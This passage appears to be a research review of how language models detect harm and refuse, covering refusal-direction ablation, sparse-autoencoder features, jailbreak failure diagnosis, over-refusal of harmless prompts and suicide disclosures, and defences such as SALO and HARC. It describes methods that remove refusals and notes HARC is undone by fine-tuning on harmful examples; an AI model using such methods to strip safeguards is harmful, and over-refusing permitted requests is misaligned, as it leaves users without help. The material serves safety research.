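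Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but independent signals can also feed a single decision. Suppose a model adds two signals and refuses if the total is above 1.5. It refuses a mildly harmful request with signals of 1 and 1, but not if either signal is removed. It refuses a more harmful request with signals of 2 and 2 unless both are removed. Removing both signals therefore stops more refusals than removing one, just as removing more directions did in the experiment, even though this model has one threshold and could have one set of components for writing refusals. The experiment is therefore better evidence for several inputs to refusal than for several complete pipelines.

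The researchers note that their training method may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms. They trained every direction to reproduce the same example answers and refusals, which they had generated using the difference-of-means direction.

### Eleven reasons to decline

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusals with different causes by computing a separate direction for each of eleven categories in Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B. Some categories concern harm, such as hate speech or help with crime. Others include incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, and "humanizing" requests that treat the model as a person.

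The directions for harmful categories were similar to each other, with a cosine of 0.92 between crime and hate speech. Directions for other kinds of refusal differed more. The cosine between the direction for incomplete requests and a general safety direction was only 0.13.

To see what the directions do, the researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. These are some of the results for Gemma, with harmful refusals before the slash and harmless ones after it:

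| Source of the direction | Cosine with crime direction | Refused after adding it | Refused after ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 1.00 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Professional advice | 0.80 | 100% / 100% | 6% / 0% |
| Humanizing requests | 0.41 | 100% / 97% | 45% / 0% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 98% / 88% | 34% / 0% |

Adding any of the directions made Gemma refuse almost everything, but the wording varied. The humanizing direction produced replies about not being human, the incomplete-request direction produced short expressions of confusion, and the directions for harmful categories produced moral judgments or disclaimers. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses.

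The refusal rates are similar partly because nearly every prompt gets a refusal at this strength, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. The researchers report that directions for incomplete requests and other categories unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. These directions also overlap with the crime direction. For example, adding 100 units of the humanizing direction adds about 41 units along the crime direction, and this overlap may account for much of the humanizing direction's effect on refusal.

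Ablation shows a clearer difference. Removing the humanizing direction ended all refusals of harmless prompts but only reduced refusals of harmful ones from 50 to 45 percent. The two kinds of refusal may have separate mechanisms, but a single signal could also explain the result, because the harmless prompts that Gemma refuses are probably close to its threshold for refusing. Removing a direction that partly overlaps with the signal would then change those replies, but not the replies to clearly harmful prompts.

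The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to see which features the categories share. For each of the eleven categories, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal at layer 20, out of 16,384. The lists contained only about 1,400 different features, and 517 appeared on every list. The researchers describe a shared core of refusal features plus a long tail of features specific to certain topics or styles. Since a sparse autoencoder activates few features on any one prompt, lists this long probably include many features with little influence on refusal, which would exaggerate the size of the core.

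### Separate circuits or a shared output?

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tried to switch off one kind of refusal without affecting another. They compared requests for harmful content with "self-reference" requests, such as those for the system prompt, in Gemma-2 9B. At layer 20, they trained one linear classifier to separate harmful prompts from neutral questions and another to separate self-reference prompts from the same questions. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees.

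With only ten prompts per group, the classifiers could have fitted any labels, as Frank's probes did, so the angle by itself means little. The researchers accept this and rely on ablation instead. For each kind of prompt, they removed the 250 sparse autoencoder features most associated with it:

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Self-reference requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
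| Harm features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

This double dissociation is between two kinds of refusal, not two stages. Removing random features had no such effect. The researchers tested only about 20 prompts of each kind, so the fall to 55 percent is a change of about nine replies.

The self-reference result is also less clear, because the refusal rates come from a program that looks for characteristic phrases. A judge model found that removing the self-reference features mostly turned formal refusals into softer deflections. Compliance rose by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, which was within the margin of error. Removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85, which was outside it. The self-reference features may therefore affect how Gemma refuses more than whether it refuses.

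These results could come from two complete circuits or from two detectors that feed the same refusal machinery. To distinguish these possibilities, Khindkar and Povarova repeated the ablations at layers 9 and 31. Removing harm features had almost no effect at layer 9 and a large one at layers 20 and 31. Removing self-reference features had a modest effect at all three layers. They interpret these different patterns across layers as evidence for two separate circuits.

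The results seem to fit a shared output at least as well. Removing the harm features at layer 31 also made Gemma comply more with self-reference requests, by 0.65 points. The top harm features there responded to apologies and warnings instead of harmful topics. Two detectors feeding one set of refusal-writing components should produce this pattern of selective effects in the middle layers and shared effects later. Either explanation allows different profiles in earlier layers, since two detectors can form at different depths. The 517 shared features in Joad and colleagues' study also favour a shared output. But Khindkar and Povarova tested only three of 42 layers, and the margin of error for the late effect on self-reference requests ran from 0.05 to 1.35.

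Activation patching would be a more direct test. A researcher could add a harm signal and a self-reference signal to neutral prompts in separate runs, then reset the same late components in both. If this prevented both kinds of refusal, they would share an output stage. If each kind depended on different late components, their circuits would be separate throughout.

### Can one direction carry both detection and wording?

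Khindkar and Povarova also added a harm direction to ten self-reference prompts that Gemma already refused. Gemma still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but in different words. It wrote that it would "not assist in any illegal or harmful activities" instead of introducing itself as an AI assistant. Terms such as "dangerous", "harmful" and "I cannot provide" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was between 1.1 and 2.2.

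The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful prompts raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. The researchers conclude that the harm direction carries both detection and refusal vocabulary, while the self-reference direction mainly carries detection.

If they are right, detection and execution overlap in one of these directions. But the harm direction might be involved only in detection. If adding it makes Gemma represent a question about its system prompt as dangerous, we would expect a refusal that mentions danger, and the model's ordinary text generation could produce the wording. Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task, which asks the model whether a request is harmful, could help settle this.

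### How backups can hide a stage

If a model has two redundant harm detectors, disabling them one at a time makes both look unimportant. The result is even more misleading if the researcher's probe reads only one of them. When that detector is disabled, the model still detects harm through the other and refuses, but the probe no longer registers detection, so refusal appears not to need it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured backups of this kind in GPT-2 small, on a task unrelated to refusal. The model has to work out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. Switching off the main attention heads for this task reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 9 percent, while known backup heads increased their output by 15 percent. Disabling a backup head reduced the preference by 0.047 when the main heads were working and by 0.104 when they were off, so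 testing backups only while the main heads work misses more than half of their importance. The backups also responded gradually as the main heads grew weaker, so partial ablation doesn't avoid the problem.

Some evidence suggests that refusal has backups too. Joad and colleagues cite work that found refusal features which stay inactive until others are suppressed. In Phi-4-mini, refusals fell sharply only when Frank disabled attention heads in several layers at once. Other results are harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing each layer's own harmful-minus-harmless direction stops refusal of about 97 percent of harmful requests, and leaving out the layer whose direction works best makes no difference. This shows that intervening at that layer is unnecessary, but not that the layer has a backup, because its output passes straight into the next layer, where removing a similar direction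 also removes most of the same signal.

Joad and colleagues found that Llama still refused 35 to 64 percent of harmful prompts after they ablated any one of their eleven directions. They suggest that Llama has redundant routes to refusal. However, ablating a better-chosen single direction removes nearly all refusals in the same model, so their directions may just have been less effective. They took each direction from a fixed position in the middle of the model, using as few as 32 prompts per group.

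Frank's tests of individual heads suggest that many parts contribute jointly to refusal rather than acting as substitutes for each other. In nine more models, Frank looked for the head with the strongest effect when its activation was copied between matched prompts. Replacing that head's activation in the refusing run with the one from the answering run closed 1.0 to 4.7 percent of the gap between the runs. Copying in the other direction generally had a smaller effect. The opposite would be more likely if each head could trigger refusal alone. Frank does not claim that the heads in different models correspond.

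### Refusal without attention

In Weng and colleagues' account, attention brings in information about harm and MLPs write the refusal. That can't be true of every language model, because Falcon-Mamba refuses harmful requests but has neither attention nor MLPs. It is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens.

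Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked whether such models represent refusal in the same way as transformers. Because separately trained models use different coordinates, the researchers ran both models on the same prompts and looked for the rotation R that best matched their activations:

minimise ‖R·X₁ − X₂‖, with RᵀR = I

Here X₁ and X₂ contain the two models' activations, and the condition on R preserves all lengths and angles. If harmful and harmless prompts differ along (1, 0) in one model and along (0, 1) in the other, a quarter turn matches them. The researchers then rotated a transformer's refusal direction into the other model and removed it there. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful requests:

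| Target model and site | Normal | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), state-space output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The result is clear in Falcon-Mamba, where Llama's direction worked about as well as the model's own, which gave 41.5 percent. It is weaker in RWKV-6 because removing a random direction also did a lot of damage. The small rise at Zamba2's attention output could be due to chance.

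A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million adjustable values and can turn any single direction into any other, so Bosco and Srinivasan go too far when they argue that the models must share a refusal direction because a rotation can't create one. Their control provides better evidence. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, a harm probe carried over from the transformer scored an AUC of 0.33, worse than guessing, compared with 1.00 for correctly matched prompts. But they fitted the rotation on both harmful and harmless prompts, so it may mainly have lined up the difference between those two groups. A stricter control would shuffle prompts only within each group.

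The models seem to share something that affects refusal, but it could be detection alone, because the direction is again the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Models trained on similar text might represent harm in similar ways but use that representation to produce refusals differently.

The best place to measure the direction also depends on the architecture. In these experiments, the direction worked well when the researchers measured it in the output of an attention or state-space block, before the model added that output to the residual stream. When they measured it in the residual stream, amplifying it often made the text incoherent. Where they added the direction back mattered much less than where they measured it.

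### Training the same model again

Models with the same architecture and training data can also differ, which may be more surprising than differences between architectures. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 models with one billion parameters each. For each of 25 collections of pretraining data, they used three base models whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then safety-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples in different orders.

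Two copies of one base model refused nearly the same jailbreak prompts, with a corrected correlation of 0.98. For different base models trained on the same data, the correlation was 0.81, not much higher than the 0.78 for models trained on different data.

The researchers then examined the internals of twelve of these models, built on three base models. The refusal directions had an average cosine of 0.95 between models built on the same base model, but −0.02, or nearly perpendicular, between models built on different ones. Removing a direction taken from a different base model did almost nothing unless the researchers first rotated it. After rotation, removing it had on average 90 percent of the effect of removing the model's own direction, and met their standard for success in 11 of the 12 models.

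The best layer and token position for finding the direction also varied between models. In one model, ablating the direction found at its best site raised the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 23 to 95 percent, but using a single site chosen for all twelve models raised it to only 45 percent. A researcher who tested only the common site might have concluded that this model relied much less on a refusal direction.

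Chang and colleagues also found a problem with measuring harm at the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had located it. In the post-trained versions of 71 of 75 base models, the "harm" direction mostly measured how an instruction ended, with the last token explaining 97 to 99 percent of the variation along it. This is probably because 84 percent of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones. In the other four models, the last token explained only 3 to 5 percent, and the researchers don't know what the direction measured.

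So it is important to check how the instructions end in other studies that use the same position. This doesn't overturn Zhao and colleagues' main result, because adding their harm direction changed whether models said a request could cause harm, which a direction that measured only final punctuation would be unlikely to do. But if their harmful and harmless instructions also ended differently, punctuation could account for part of the grouping by harmfulness that they found at the last instruction token.

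### Can the location vary without the function changing?

The three-stage account is compatible with this variation in directions and locations. Models might all go through detection, decision and execution without using the same layers, heads or coordinates. Refusals for different reasons could also begin with different detectors but share the later stages.

One of Chang and colleagues' experiments supports a version of this reply. For each prompt, they measured how far model A's activation lay along A's refusal direction and how far B's lay along B's. They then changed A's value to match B's by adding

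σ_A × (z_B − z_A)

along A's own direction. Here z is a model's value for the prompt in standard deviations from its average, and σ_A is the size of one standard deviation in A. The only thing that passed from B to A was one number per prompt.

Giving model A the values from model B for the same prompts raised the correlation between their refusals from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90 in the first three pairs of models. Across all twelve pairs, it closed about half the gap between models from different base models and copies of the same one. Assigning B's values to the wrong prompts made A less like B. The number therefore seems to play a similar role in both models, although they represent it along nearly perpendicular directions. This shows that the models share a refusal signal late in the model, but it doesn't show that they share all three stages.

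The reply can't be tested if researchers can choose a new layer, token, direction and method for every model after seeing which ones work. With enough choices, they will nearly always find something that looks like each stage. They could also explain away any failed ablation by saying that an unknown backup mechanism took over.

The choice of method alone can make a large difference. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared attention heads in two versions of a model on nine tasks. One method selected 90 heads in the first version, but only 31 of them were among the 100 with the largest effects when the researchers disabled heads one by one. When the researchers ranked heads by those effects instead, the two versions' top-ten lists barely overlapped, with an average overlap equivalent to one shared head in total across all nine tasks.

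To be testable, the reply would have to specify in advance how to find each stage in a new model and what changing it should do. Chang and colleagues did something like this for their refusal signal. They used the first twelve models to choose layer 13 and the last token of the prompt, and recorded that choice before testing models trained on 24 other data collections. They then checked whether differences between two models' signals matched differences in which prompts the models refused. The match met their threshold for a strong link in 21 of the 24 collections and was moderate in the other three.

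A similar test of the three-stage account might start from the prediction that changing the detection site alters both harm judgments and refusals, while changing the decision site alters only refusals. If ablating a component failed to stop the behaviour and someone attributed this to a backup component, they would have to find the backup and show that disabling both stops the behaviour. Otherwise the failure should count against the three-stage account.

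## Can the stages explain why a model wrongly complies or wrongly refuses?

If detection, decision and execution are real parts of a model, they should help to explain its mistakes. A model could answer a harmful request because it missed the harm, or because it noticed the harm and didn't act on it. It could refuse a harmless request because it took it for a harmful one, or because something triggered a refusal without any judgment about harm. Each failure should leave a different pattern in the measurements:

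| Failure | Request | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | harmful | low | low |
| Harm noticed but not acted on | harmful | high | low |
| False alarm | harmless | high | high |
| Refusal without a harm judgment | harmless | low | high |

The refusal signal just before a reply usually matches the reply itself, so the diagnosis depends mostly on the harm signal.

Refusal without a harm judgment would count against a simple pipeline, because refusal would need some trigger other than detection.

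Missed harm and ignored harm can be hard to tell apart, because a probe may detect a harm signal that is too weak to cause a refusal. Sarvam-30B's failures in Indian languages could be either. Ignored harm seems more likely for the looped models that refused less when run with a single loop, since probes could still detect harm almost perfectly.

### A perception score and a decision score

Weng and colleagues turned their measurements of attention and MLP updates into two scores for each prompt. Both come from the answer onset, before the model has written anything. The perception score uses harm probes on the attention updates at a few layers:

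P = average of (s − μ) / σ

Here s is a probe's output before it becomes a probability, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that output on the training prompts. Suppose the probes at two layers output 3 and 5, their means are 1 and 2, and both standard deviations are 2. The standardised values are 1 and 1.5, so P is 1.25.

The decision score D, which despite its name measures execution, is the average refusal writing score of a few MLP layers. For each model, the researchers chose which layers to use for P and D. For P, they used neighbouring layers where the probes worked about as well as at the best layer. For D, they normally used the first sustained run of later layers that wrote more refusal for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. In Llama-3.1 8B, P comes from layers 11 to 13 and D from layers 14 to 18, so D leaves out the last layers, where the same researchers had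 found the strongest refusal writing.

They then compared the average scores of several groups of prompts in three models:

| Prompts | Perception | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, answered | low | low |
| Plainly harmful requests, refused | high | high |
| Harmful requests under attacks that weaken detection | very low | fairly low |
| Harmful requests under attacks that leave detection partly intact | higher | weak |
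| Harmless requests that look risky, refused | above similar requests that the models answered, below plainly harmful ones | above similar requests that the models answered |

"Low" and "high" are relative to other prompts in the same model, and a score of zero isn't a threshold for refusing.

The two scores overlap a good deal. When the researchers used them to choose a reminder to add to each prompt, combining the scores, each averaged across layers, gave an error rate only 1.5 percentage points lower than using the better score alone. Using each layer's values separately worked considerably better, so averaging discards useful information.

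### Two kinds of wrongful compliance

The attack with the highest success rate had the lowest perception scores in all three models, as we would expect if the disguise kept the models from recognising the harm. Other attacks also succeeded often. They left more of the harm signal in place, but refusal writing was still weak. In another group of attacks, refusal writing stayed nearly as strong as for plainly harmful requests, and fewer attacks succeeded.

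These are correlations, but Weng and colleagues also ran their patching test in reverse, inserting attention updates from harmless prompts while the models processed 100 matching harmful ones. The number of prompts the models complied with changed as follows:

| Model | Normal run | Attention from harmless prompt | Same, with later MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | 4 | 22 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 16 | 11 |
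| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Failing to detect harm can evidently cause Gemma to wrongly comply, and probably Qwen3-8B too. But both models still refused most of the prompts, perhaps because attention at other layers continued to bring in information about harm.

The main evidence that a model can detect harm and still comply comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. For some attacks, activations at the last token of the instruction stayed close to those of refused harmful prompts, while activations at the last template token moved towards those of answered prompts. Zhao and colleagues also tested Latent Guard, their detector based on the harm representation, on prompts that the model had failed to refuse. For one class of attack on Qwen2, it identified 75 percent as harmful, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.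 Qwen2's activations apparently contained the information needed to refuse most of these prompts.

The other 25 percent may be cases of missed harm, so a single class of attack may cause both kinds of failure. The measurement is also somewhat uncertain, because the harm direction at that token can track how an instruction ends, and attacks often change the ending.

### How much harm does a model see in a request it wrongly refuses?

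Harmless requests often contain alarming words, as when a user asks a model to translate a threatening sentence or judge its tone. To study such cases, Weng and colleagues used XSTest and EvoRefuse, two test sets of acceptable prompts that resemble unsafe ones. They divided each set into prompts that a model refused and those it answered.

The refused prompts had higher average perception and decision scores. The higher decision score is unsurprising, since it measures support for refusal words just before the model writes a refusal. The perception score is more informative. On XSTest, it was higher for refused prompts than for answered ones in every model, but lower than for plainly harmful requests, so the refused prompts seem to have triggered a weak false detection of harm.

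Zhao and colleagues seem to have found something different. Refused harmless prompts lay nearer to the harmless group at the last instruction token, and they conclude in their summary that models sometimes refuse requests they represent as harmless, which would mean refusing without a harm judgment.

The two findings can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose the average harm signal is 0.1 for harmless prompts that the model answered, 0.4 for harmless prompts it refused and 1.0 for harmful prompts it refused. Since 0.4 is closer to 0.1 than to 1.0, a comparison of distances puts the wrongly refused prompts in the harmless group, even though their harm signal is stronger than that of the harmless prompts the model answered. Weng and colleagues themselves describe over-refusal as "weak harmfulness recognition accompanied by elevated refusal writing", which is close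 to Zhao and colleagues' view.

The studies also measured harm at different tokens. The perception score comes from the answer onset, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model will refuse. The probes behind the score may have partly learned to detect refusal, because models such as Llama-3.1 8B refused most of the harmful prompts in the matched pairs and few of the harmless ones. The raised perception score might then reflect the coming refusal rather than a judgment of harm. Measuring the same prompts at both tokens would help test this, as would asking the model whether each prompt could cause harm.

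Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted activations from Llama-2 7B Chat. Harmful and wrongly refused prompts were separate at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in deeper layers. The model might therefore distinguish the two kinds of request at first and treat them alike later. However, the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so groups that overlap in the plots may still be separate in the model.

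### Do wrongful and correct refusals share a mechanism?

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue that over-refusal is distinct from correct refusal. If over-refusal is a false alarm, the two should share much of the same machinery. The researchers gave Llama-3.1 8B legitimate tasks involving sensitive text and computed a direction for over-refusal by comparing the prompts it refused with harmless ones it answered. At layer 17, this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the usual refusal direction. The wrongly refused prompts also lay close to answered prompts for the same task, not in a separate region for refusals.

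This closeness is weak evidence about what the model judged. Two translation requests are similar whatever text they contain, so the distance between prompts can depend mostly on the task. This objection applies less to Zhao and colleagues' result, because the harmless prompts that were refused changed groups between two tokens of the same prompt.

Maskey and colleagues also intervened on the model:

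| | Before | Usual refusal direction ablated | Steering specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Correct refusals | 65% | 20% | 30% |

The paper emphasises that ablation removed more correct refusals than wrongful ones, but it still removed over half of the wrongful ones, which suggests that the two kinds share part of their mechanism. Task-specific steering was more selective but still removed more than half of the correct refusals. The main data contained only 48 wrongful refusals, all on sentiment analysis or translation, so it is hard to say how much over-refusal differs between tasks in general.

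### How training can link harmless wording to refusal

Models can learn to refuse harmless prompts even when every training example has the right answer. Chen and colleagues explain this with gradients, the changes to a model's weights that each example calls for. Let m be the log-probability of a refusal to a harmless prompt minus that of a helpful answer. One small training step on harmful examples changes m by about

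η × (g_refuse · g_harm − g_help · g_harm)

where η is the step size, g_harm is the average gradient from the harmful examples, and the other two are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse or help with the harmless prompt. If the two products are 0.6 and 0.2 and η is 0.1, m rises by 0.04, so the harmless prompt moves slightly towards refusal. In Llama-2 7B Chat, the gradients from harmful examples did resemble g_refuse more than g_help on prompts prone to over-refusal.

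This explains a pressure towards refusal, though correct examples of harmless prompts push the other way. Some of the resemblance is expected, because g_harm and g_refuse both teach the model to write similar refusals.

The wording of those refusals seems to matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the answers used in safety training into a refusal statement and an explanation, and finds that the refusal statement contributes significantly to false refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to associate refusal with phrases in the harmful training examples, including phrases that are harmless in themselves.

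A phrase like this could trigger refusal without any judgment about harm, or it could do so by making the model overestimate harm. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right just by changing the training data and counting refusals. They would also have to measure the harm signal when the phrase appears.

### When noticing danger should not lead to refusal

All four predicted failures are based on the assumption that a model should refuse when it detects harm. That assumption is often wrong when a user discloses thoughts of suicide. The model should recognise the danger, but refusing to engage may leave the person without support.

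Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested how eight models respond to such disclosures. They used about 1,500 posts from a Reddit support community and two other sets of posts about self-harm. One judge model checked whether each reply refused to engage, which included only offering generic sympathy or referring the person elsewhere. Another checked for 29 problems, such as overlooking distress or giving inaccurate information. In one condition, the models also received a response protocol that the researchers had developed with clinicians. These are some of the results for the Reddit posts:

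| Model | Refused | Flagged for a problem | Refused, with protocol | Flagged, with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 10.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.5% | 26.5% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Refusal counts would be a poor measure of safety here. MedGemma almost never refused, yet the judge flagged nearly two thirds of its replies. Telling Llama which signs of distress a post contained, without giving it the protocol, cut its refusals to 1.2 percent but increased flagged replies to 71.8 percent.

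The refusals seem to depend partly on the mechanism models use for harmful requests. Goel and colleagues computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. On a set of Reddit posts that included every post Llama had refused, ablating this direction lowered refusals from 34.0 to 0.3 percent. But flagged replies rose from 48.2 to 71.9 percent, and the share of replies that named the risk of suicide or self-harm fell from 73.7 to 52.6 percent. Ablating a random direction had little effect on these measures. The refusal direction may therefore help the model acknowledge danger as well as refuse.

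The protocol reduced refusals and weakened the refusal signal in Phi-4-mini. When the researchers restored the weakened part of the signal, refusals rose from 1.7 to 10.5 percent. Even so, the judge flagged only 3.7 percent of the replies, compared with 44.7 percent without the protocol. The protocol must have improved the replies in some way other than by suppressing refusal.

Goel and colleagues note that their results don't establish that models mistake disclosures for harmful requests. They also used a language model to judge the replies, and didn't test whether the replies would help people in distress. Still, the study exposes a gap in the simple diagnosis, because a signal for danger doesn't distinguish a person at risk from a person asking for help to cause harm. The two need different responses, so if models have a decision stage, it would need to tell them apart.

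### From group averages to a single failure

Weng and colleagues' group scores cannot show why a model failed on a particular prompt. If a group's average perception score is 0.5, every prompt might score 0.5, or half might score 0 and half 1. In the second case, the model missed the harm in some requests and noticed it in others, but the average would look like a moderate weakness across all of them.

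Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, examine one failure at a time. They start with a harmful request that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. They copy individual sparse autoencoder features from the refused run into the answered one, choosing the most promising change at each step, until the model begins its reply as it did for the original request. In Llama-3.1 8B, this took about six changes on average.

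In one case, two changes in a middle layer were enough to restore refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature associated with harmless coding requests. The model may therefore have complied both because its harm signal was weakened and because it had evidence that the request was harmless. A single harm score would not show both causes. But the features are hard to interpret. In an early layer, the last change that restored refusal strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmless questions, and the researchers suspect that they misunderstood what it represents.

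Over-refusals are also hard to trace to one component. When Maskey and colleagues replaced the output of individual attention heads, even the most influential replacements reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals.

A change that repairs a failure may not reveal its cause, since a stronger harm signal could compensate for a fault in a later stage. A better test would diagnose each failure first and then try both repairs on it. If the diagnosis is right, restoring the harm signal should work best where the model failed to detect the harm, and strengthening refusal writing should work best where it detected the harm but answered anyway.

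## Should defences act on each stage?

If a model can fail either by not detecting harm or by detecting it and answering anyway, the two failures may need different repairs. A better detector should help with the first, and making detection lead to refusal more reliably should help with the second. Developers can also protect the last stage, so that a decision to refuse still produces a refusal. Researchers have built defences for each of these points, and several work well, though not always because of the stage they act on.

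### Reading harm from the model's own activations

Latent Guard, the detector proposed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, is the simplest defence of this kind. It checks whether the activation at an instruction's last token is closer to the harmful group or the harmless one. The model has already computed that activation, so the check needs no second model and adds almost no computation. The same comparison can catch over-refusals, where the model is about to refuse an instruction whose activation lies in the harmless group. Latent Guard's main weakness is that it depends on the activation at a single token.

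Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* that there are better places to look than the end of the prompt. They copied activations from harmful requests into matching harmless ones in Qwen2.5-3B, three adjacent layers at a time, and recorded how often the model then refused. Across 40 pairs of prompts, the model refused most often when they copied activations at the harmful word and the tokens right after it, and less often when they did so at the last token.

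Their detector, SALO, therefore uses activations from every token of the prompt, in a selected band of layers. It slides small filters over them, each covering three layers and two to five tokens, and keeps each filter's highest value. This should help against attacks that add text after a request, because later text can't change the activations over the request, although rewording the request can.

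The researchers trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts, after removing those labelled as jailbreaks. They then set its threshold so that it flagged 10 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and did the same for a linear probe. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each one detected:

| Model and type of attack | Linear probe | SALO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, no attack | 93.4% | 98.3% |
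| Llama-3.1 8B, text added after the request | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, natural-sounding disguise | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B, no attack | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Mistral 7B, text added after the request | 71.0% | 96.5% |
| Mistral 7B, natural-sounding disguise | 32.0% | 98.8% |

Most of SALO's benefit seems to come from searching every position for the strongest signal, and only a little from following the "refusal trajectory" across layers and tokens that Hu and colleagues credit. In one of their tests, a version whose filters covered only one layer and one token still detected 80.0 percent of the added-text attacks on Llama and 98.0 percent of the disguised requests. When they averaged over positions instead of keeping the highest value, detection of disguised requests fell to 0. The signal could also represent harm rather than an intention to refuse.

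SALO still detected 84.3 percent of the prompts in an attack designed to evade it. But a false alarm rate of 10 percent would be far too high for a public chatbot, even if ordinary traffic contains fewer misleading prompts than XSTest does. The researchers also warn that SALO may miss an encoded request if the model doesn't decode it.

### Tying refusal to the harm signal

Detectors like these don't change how the model itself refuses, whereas *HARC* trains the model so that its harm and refusal signals rise together. The researchers first measured both signals in Llama-3.1 8B during successful attacks. One attack left the harm signal strong and suppressed the refusal signal, another did the reverse, and a third suppressed both. The second result is odd, because a model with a strong refusal signal should refuse. The refusal direction may not actually measure refusal in the late layer they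 used.

They then took the same measurements over the first 32 tokens of the answer. In two of the three attacks, the harm signal was strong once the model was writing harmful content, even if it had been weak while the model read the prompt. HARC therefore trains the model at both points. On a harmful prompt, the training loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

where each p is the cosine between an activation and the corresponding direction, and m is a target. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_refusal is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, training pushes both signals down. Other parts of the loss teach the model refusal text and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

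The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. Attack success is an average over four attacks, and general ability an average over five tests:

| Model and training | Attack success | XSTest prompts refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ordinary training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% |
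| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7% |

HARC reduced both harmful answers and wrongful refusals, which is unusual for a defence. But the results don't show that it made refusal depend more on detection. The loss adds a separate term for each signal, so a model could learn to raise both the harm and refusal signals on harmful prompts without using one to produce the other. A direct test would be to weaken the harm signal in the model before and after HARC training, and check whether refusals fall more after training.

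HARC helped least with requests disguised as code, where attack success fell only from 35.0 to 29.0 percent in Llama and from 41.7 to 34.0 percent in Qwen. The original models barely detected harm in these requests. This fits the division into stages, since a stronger link from detection to refusal can't help if the model hasn't detected harm. The paper adds that training had almost no gradient because the activations were nearly perpendicular to both directions. This seems wrong, as the gradient of a cosine is largest when the two vectors are perpendicular. A likelier reason is that the training data contained few or no requests of this kind.

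Applying HARC requires access to the model's weights, and anyone else with that access can undo it. The researchers removed its protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. They did not test HARC against attackers who know how it works but can only write prompts.

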